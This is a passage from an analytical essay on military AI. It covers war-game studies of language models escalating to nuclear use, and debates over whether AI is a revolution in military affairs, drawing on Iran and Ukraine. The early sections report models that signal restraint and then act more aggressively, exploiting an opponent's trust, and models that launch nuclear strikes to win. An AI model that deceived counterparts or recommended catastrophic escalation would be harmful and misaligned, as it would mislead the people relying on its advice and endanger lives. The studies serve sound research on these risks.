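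An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that they could only make things worse. This is fair, since real accidents can also stop an attack, as when an order never arrives or a missile fails. The critique also notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes or anything higher in at most 11% of its moves. Still, the accident rule explains only the last step, because GPT-5.2 had already chosen to escalate most of the way.

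Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and the models never chose any of them. The mildest action they chose was to return their forces to where they started, which they did 45 times. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming". But his scoring gave territory to whichever side escalated more, so conceding lost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much. A real leader might give up a little territory to avoid a nuclear war, but Payne's game offered little reward for doing so.

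### Training or the rules of the game

The escalation has several possible explanations. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the training texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and cover much less about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing their threats. They keep their doubts for private meetings that the training texts don't cover.

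League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the objectives of the game instead. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, even when Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson don't know which difference from Payne's design mattered, because they ran each version just a few times and their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. Their other games also give the training explanation some support. In a set of Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before.

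Two studies from August 2026 help separate these explanations, though neither repeats Payne's full tournament. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action in 76 nuclear crises. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The models answered single questions, with no opponent and no score to win.

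Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, set up nearly the opposite situation. Nine models advised a nuclear power on the last move of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt told them that their leaders expected to win, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when it was already far ahead. The same model almost never recommended nuclear use in the other study, which strongly suggests that the goal and the rules matter a great deal.

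The rules can't fully explain the results, because other models behaved differently under the same rules. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than the Claude in Payne's tournament, never launched in English when the sides were level or it was ahead, but did so in 90% of runs when launching was the only way to win. This resembles GPT-5.2's behaviour under Payne's deadlines. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far ahead, it launched in 40% of runs in English but none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and varied the language he told the model to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese, often using moral terms that weren't in the prompt. This is good evidence that training texts affect the decision, at least in models that already hold back some of the time.

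Payne also suggests that the training developers use to make models helpful and harmless made GPT-5.2 very reluctant to escalate, though the prospect of certain defeat could overcome that reluctance. This fits his results, but he cannot check it without access to OpenAI's training. The evidence favours a mixed explanation, in which training affects how reluctant a model is to escalate and the game's objective determines how much pressure it faces to do so.

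### Skill without fear

Payne's results cast some doubt on his 2021 view that machines are bad at reading minds. The models constantly discussed what their opponents believed and how their own reputations looked, and Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move about two-thirds of the time. But the models could also misread an opponent badly when it mattered. In one game, GPT-5.2 was losing as the deadline approached, and Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay conventional just before it chose the nuclear campaign that the accident rule made worse. People also misread their opponents, as LeMay did.

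The evidence for deception is weaker than it sounds. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but in the middle of the escalation ladder it went further than it had signalled in 70% of cases. Payne (2026) describes this as building trust and then exploiting it in *Shall we play a game?*, his summary for King's College London. But according to the rules, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, together with the action. A false signal could therefore affect a model's reputation, but could not mislead its opponent about the current move. Payne also asked the models for a signal and an action separately, which more or less invited them to make the two differ. Still, the models learned to use this opportunity in different ways, and their written reasoning often mentions exploiting an opponent's expectations, so it would be wrong to dismiss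 the behaviour entirely.

This changes Payne's 2018 argument more than it refutes it. Evolution gave people both the ability to read an enemy and the fear of what the enemy might do, and the two usually come together. Language models seem to have learned much of that ability from human writing. Payne doubts that they have the fear, and thinks the taboo on nuclear weapons may depend partly on horror that a machine does not feel. If so, a machine could become a capable strategist and still lack some of the emotions that have restrained human strategists.

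Nobody has yet reported how people would play Payne's game, so this has not been tested directly. He compares the models with real leaders since 1945, whose cities were at risk. People in a war game, like the models, have nothing to lose, and League and Dawson note that such games push human players towards action. The best comparison Payne cites is a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but that simulation had no nuclear options. Payne also considers the possibility that the human taboo on using nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks and has never faced enough pressure.

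For now, the practical issue is the advice models give. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he expects models to increasingly shape what human strategists discuss. *I, Warbot* describes this kind of human-machine team, which needs the machine's advice to be at least consistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times. On 24% of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

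## Is AI a revolution in military affairs?

Scharre and Payne both describe AI as revolutionary, but they would judge a revolution by different criteria. Scharre asks whether a military fights much better once it has worked out how to use the technology, which is close to Krepinevich's definition of a revolution in military affairs. Payne asks whether people still make the decisions. A technology could transform every army and still fail Payne's test if it left the decisions to people, which he thinks is roughly what nuclear weapons did.

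### The four battlegrounds

During the industrial revolution, coal and steel output became measures of national strength, and oil became something countries would fight over. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that he wrote *Four Battlegrounds* to find the equivalents for AI. He settled on data, computing hardware, human talent, and the institutions that turn the other three into something useful. According to Hoffman, he sees the Pentagon's slow purchasing system as a bigger obstacle than any lack of computing power or clever algorithms.

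A country can have plenty of data, chips and talent and still use them badly. Scharre's example, in *Interview with a Drone Expert on the Future of AI Warfare*, is the aircraft carrier, which Britain invented before losing its lead to Japan and the United States. As with French tanks in 1940, knowing how to use the technology mattered more than having it. Horowitz (2018) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the Royal Navy was the best in the world with battleships, so it wanted carriers mainly to launch spotter aircraft for them. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare.

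By this standard, Scharre did not think the revolution had arrived when he spoke to the Carnegie Council, about six years after his first book came out. He said the "big game-changing application" of AI in war was still unclear, and cited estimates that the US military spent about 1% of its budget on AI.

### Swarms and the chain of command

Swarms are the best candidate for a way of fighting that would also need a new kind of organisation. In a swarm, each drone moves independently but responds to the others, like players in a football team. A large drone attack without this coordination isn't a swarm. Ten thousand drones hunting separately might waste hundreds of attacks on the same few tanks, whereas a swarm could share out the targets and approach them from several sides.

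In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre argues that armies have layers of command because nobody could give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. A squad has about 7 to 14 soldiers, roughly the size of a sports team, and each commander above it directs three to five units.

If a squad has ten soldiers and every larger unit combines four smaller ones, a platoon has 40 soldiers, a company 160, a battalion 640, a brigade 2,560 and a division 10,240. The division therefore needs five levels of command above the squad. If software could coordinate 10,000 machines directly, most of those levels would lose their main purpose.

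Payne (2018), in the *Survival* article *Artificial Intelligence*, also expects AI to flatten military hierarchies, which he traces to the need to control and motivate large bodies of men. Drones don't need motivating, but the people who supply and repair them do. Layers of command also let part of an army carry on when it loses contact with headquarters, and a drone swarm would need its own way to cope when jamming cuts it off. So AI might thin out the hierarchy without abolishing it.

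Scharre thinks armies that fight mainly by swarming are "likely decades away, if at all". Israel allegedly used the first true drone swarm in Gaza in 2021, but he told 80,000 Hours that most drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled and did not cooperate with each other. He used a round figure of 10,000 drones on the front, which would need 10,000 operators. Autonomy would let one person launch a hundred drones, which could change how armies recruit and organise even without true swarming.

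### Payne's two revolutions

In the *Survival* article, subtitled "A Revolution in Strategic Affairs?", Payne counts only two revolutions. The first began about 100,000 years ago, when humans developed language, self-reflection and a richer understanding of other minds, and the second is AI. Gunpowder, steam and tanks changed the character of war in between, but commanders still gained from surprise and from concentrating their forces, and humans still made strategy.

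Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for this scheme. The American strategist Bernard Brodie reportedly said on hearing of the atomic bomb that everything he had written was obsolete. The political scientist Robert Jervis later gave a more careful argument that the weapons were revolutionary. Conventional defences mostly work by denial, stopping an attacker from getting what it wants, while nuclear weapons work by threatening punishment. Once two countries both have arsenals that can survive a first strike, the side losing a limited war can still destroy the winner.

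Payne accepts that nuclear weapons made punishment far more important, but argues that they didn't change the essentials of strategy. Countries had threatened punishment before 1945, and afterwards they could still practise denial by hiding and hardening what an enemy might attack. Leaders still had to judge an opponent's fear and resolve, as Kennedy did during the Cuban missile crisis.

However, Payne's own account suggests that nuclear weapons largely met the criteria for a revolution in military affairs. They required new ideas, such as protecting the forces needed for retaliation, and new organisations, such as Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers and came to dominate the US Air Force. Payne can call these changes unrevolutionary only because he is asking about psychology. His test is so strict that it puts the tank and the hydrogen bomb in the same category,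 which makes it little help to a general deciding whether to reorganise an army.

In the 2018 book, Payne compares AI with writing, which he thinks also altered the psychological basis of strategy, so his account may not give exactly two revolutions. He sees AI as the bigger departure because writing only stores and carries information, whereas AI can make decisions.

### Tactical and strategic effects

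Payne expected AI to be useful in tactics before strategy, because tasks such as aiming and steering have fairly clear goals, while in strategy both the goals and the data are less clear. Tactical machines could still have strategic effects, because better fighting power would add up across many battles and shift the balance between states. A single tactical system might also upset nuclear deterrence. Payne imagined groups of underwater robots that wait in narrow ocean passages and detect the submarines that nuclear powers rely on to retaliate after a first strike.

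These effects would fit a revolution in military affairs quite well. Payne argues that a revolution in strategy itself begins only when machines help decide what to fight for, how much risk to take or when to escalate. He describes an AI "oracle" that advises leaders by testing their theories and finding an enemy's weaknesses. It would be free of groupthink and wounded pride, but might misunderstand what its leaders wanted.

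Payne has been careful with the word "revolution" since then. "There is always a revolution happening in strategic studies", he told the Carnegie Council in 2021, and he suggested that people have books to sell. He would use the word only in a psychological sense, to describe non-human minds making decisions about killing.

### The two authors on war's nature

Hoffman's claim that both Scharre and Payne expect war's nature to stay the same leaves out Payne's view of decision-making and slightly oversimplifies Scharre's position. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre writes that future wars could still be fights between humans, with AI systems in between as tanks and aircraft are now, which supports Hoffman. But his warnings about losing control of a war count against Hoffman's claim, and in the *Interview with a Drone Expert* he goes further, saying AI could "transform the very strategy and psychology of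 war". He reasons that battles have lulls because people need rest, and machines do not. Human players of computer games have described the pressure of facing an AI that never lets up.

Scharre and Payne both think machines could take over much of the decision-making, but they differ on why that matters. Scharre worries more about speed, so a machine that thought exactly like a person but a thousand times faster would still concern him. Most of that worry would disappear if machines took a week over every decision, but Payne would still worry that they did not think like people.

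### An enabler, or more of the same

Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which made many other technologies possible, and objects to treating it as a weapon. He also distinguishes a technology from a military innovation, which is a significant change in how a military behaves and fights. In 2018 he thought that AI had not yet produced such an innovation, and that its use in war was not even comparable to the first use of tanks. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have made the comparison with tanks out of date, but the distinction between a technology and a military innovation still holds.

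The comparison with electricity suggests a bigger change than it seems to, because electricity and engines were part of the industrialisation of war, which Murray counts as a full military revolution. Scharre uses the same comparison to argue that AI will redistribute power among nations. If the comparison is right, AI may be too broad to be one RMA and could instead produce several over decades.

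Other sceptics see continuity. Noël (2018) argues that military AI continues the 1990s RMA of sensors, networks and precision weapons. He makes an exception for a truly autonomous "strong AI", which he, much like Payne, thinks could change the nature of war. Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, place the latest systems in a long line of technologies for shortening the time between finding a target and hitting it.

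Anthony King, a British scholar of war, thinks AI's main military use is intelligence. In *AI At War* (King 2023), his review of *Four Battlegrounds*, he calls AI a revolutionary way of seeing "the other side of the hill", but doubts that it will radically transform combat. He thinks machine learning is too brittle for fighting in a city full of civilians, where there is little reliable training data. He also does not expect an algorithm to make the mix of military and political judgements that command decisions involve.

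King also says that Scharre had substantially changed his mind since *Army of None*, shifting his focus from killer robots to data and industrial policy. The emphasis did change, but *Four Battlegrounds* still discusses swarms and the battlefield singularity. Scharre was also already interested in organisation in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014), where he argued that the advantage would go to militaries that worked out the doctrine, training and command structures for swarms.

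### Iran: more targets, little sign of a better result

The American and Israeli air war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, fits King's description well. The US military reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the United States had not carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history. The US military used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources. Its AI tools help to identify objects, compare possible plans, match weapons to targets and estimate harm to civilians. They don't turn raw data into approved targets by themselves.

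John Arquilla, an American defence analyst, argues that this speed achieved little. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), he puts the average for the opening weeks at around 500 targets a day and calculates that this left just under three minutes for each. That figure holds only if one team handled the targets in turn, day and night. Ten teams working at once would have had nearly half an hour per target. But the pressure to work fast was probably real. Noah Sylvia, a RUSI specialist, told The National (*AI at war in Iran*, 2026) that the faster tempo pushed commanders to create targets more quickly.

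On the first day, a US strike hit a school in Minab. Arquilla gives the death toll as 150, including 120 children, while RUSI puts it at nearly 200 civilians. Both cite outdated data about the site, which was next to a Revolutionary Guard facility. RUSI treats the strike as a human error, and Arquilla treats it as a joint failure of people and machines, since people approved it without checking recent satellite images. Checking takes time, so a faster campaign makes such mistakes more likely unless the military adds people or improves its checks.

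Arquilla's main argument is that the bombing did not make Iran's government submit, and that AI could not have fixed this. The United States dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than fell on Nazi Germany and still lost. If destroying targets does not make a government give in, finding them faster will not help much. Speed can matter when an army is there to exploit it. In the *Interview with a Drone Expert*, Scharre recalls that bombing of Iraqi headquarters and radios in 2003 left commanders reacting to where American troops had been, while the troops drove on towards Baghdad. (Arquilla thinks the wider bombing of Iraqi cities and infrastructure did little for that advance.)

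It is hard to say how much of the disappointing result in Iran was due to air power, let alone AI. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* points out that the United States also used naval fires, a blockade, sanctions and diplomacy, so it would be a mistake to credit or blame air power alone. There is also no similar war without AI to compare it with. We can conclude only that AI probably helped to raise the tempo and that no matching political gain has appeared.

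Iran reportedly used AI for targeting too. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* describes how MizarVision, a satellite company in Shanghai, published AI-labelled images of American aircraft and missile defences, and Iran later attacked some of the sites shown. Iran may have known about those sites anyway, but the case supports Horowitz's suggestion that commercial AI could spread quickly and leave its first users with only a short lead. In 2018 Payne expected a small advantage in the quality of AI to be decisive.

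### Ukraine: a new tactic on a slow front

Arquilla is much more hopeful about AI in Ukraine. He describes operators who guide several drones into the battle area and identify targets, then let AI take over for the final strike. AI can also finish an attack when Russian jamming cuts the radio link. This partly answers King's objection, because a person has already made the difficult judgement about what to attack. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, which picked its own target, did not have that safeguard.

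Arquilla thinks Ukraine's growing use of AI drones has helped to hold back a much larger Russian force, which has gained less ground per day than the British did on the Somme in 1916. AI may well have helped, but he does not separate its effect from that of ordinary drones, artillery and mines. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that drones seem to make the front more static because they reveal any force that gathers for an assault, but a drone with a human pilot can do that too. Comparing how often AI-guided and remotely piloted drones hit their targets under the same jamming would be a better measure of AI's effect than the speed of the Russian advance.

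The result at sea is more dramatic. By Scharre's account, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and sank or damaged warships worth hundreds of millions, largely neutralising Russia's Black Sea Fleet. That ratio of roughly ten to one is similar to the tenfold gain Krepinevich looked for, although cost is only a rough guide to military effectiveness. The boats probably succeeded mostly because they were cheap and had no crews, rather than because of their software.

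The front in Ukraine is static, and drones there seem so far to have helped whichever side is defending. This is at odds with Payne's prediction in the *Survival* article that AI should favour the attacker. He reasoned that attackers have the initiative, which matters more when machines act quickly, and that human defenders fight hard partly because people hate losing what they have, a feeling machines would not share. But his later experiments found some of the same bias in language models, and Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he was not sure the argument was valid.

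The deadlock in Ukraine could be temporary. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre recalls that infantry crossing open ground faced an average of two shots per soldier in Napoleon's time and 200 by 1916. Armies took until early 1918 to adapt their tactics. Ukraine could be at a similar early stage, where the technology has arrived but nobody has found a good way to attack with it. The deadlock could also last if cheap drones keep making large attacks easy to see and stop.

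Ukraine has come closer to a revolution in military affairs than the United States did in Iran, because it has begun to change how its forces fight as well as how quickly they do so. AI has not yet produced a clear, separate rise in military effectiveness in either war.

| Element of an RMA | Iran, 2026 | Ukraine, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI helps to find targets and plan strikes | AI guides some drones through the final attack, despite jamming |
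| Concepts | Strategic bombing, but faster | Constant drone surveillance and partly autonomous strikes; few true swarms |
| Organisation | People still approve strikes; little sign of a new command structure | One operator can oversee several drones; no sign that armies have lost their layers |
| Measured effect | About 500 targets a day; no clear political gain | Slow Russian advances and heavy Russian losses at sea; AI's share unknown |
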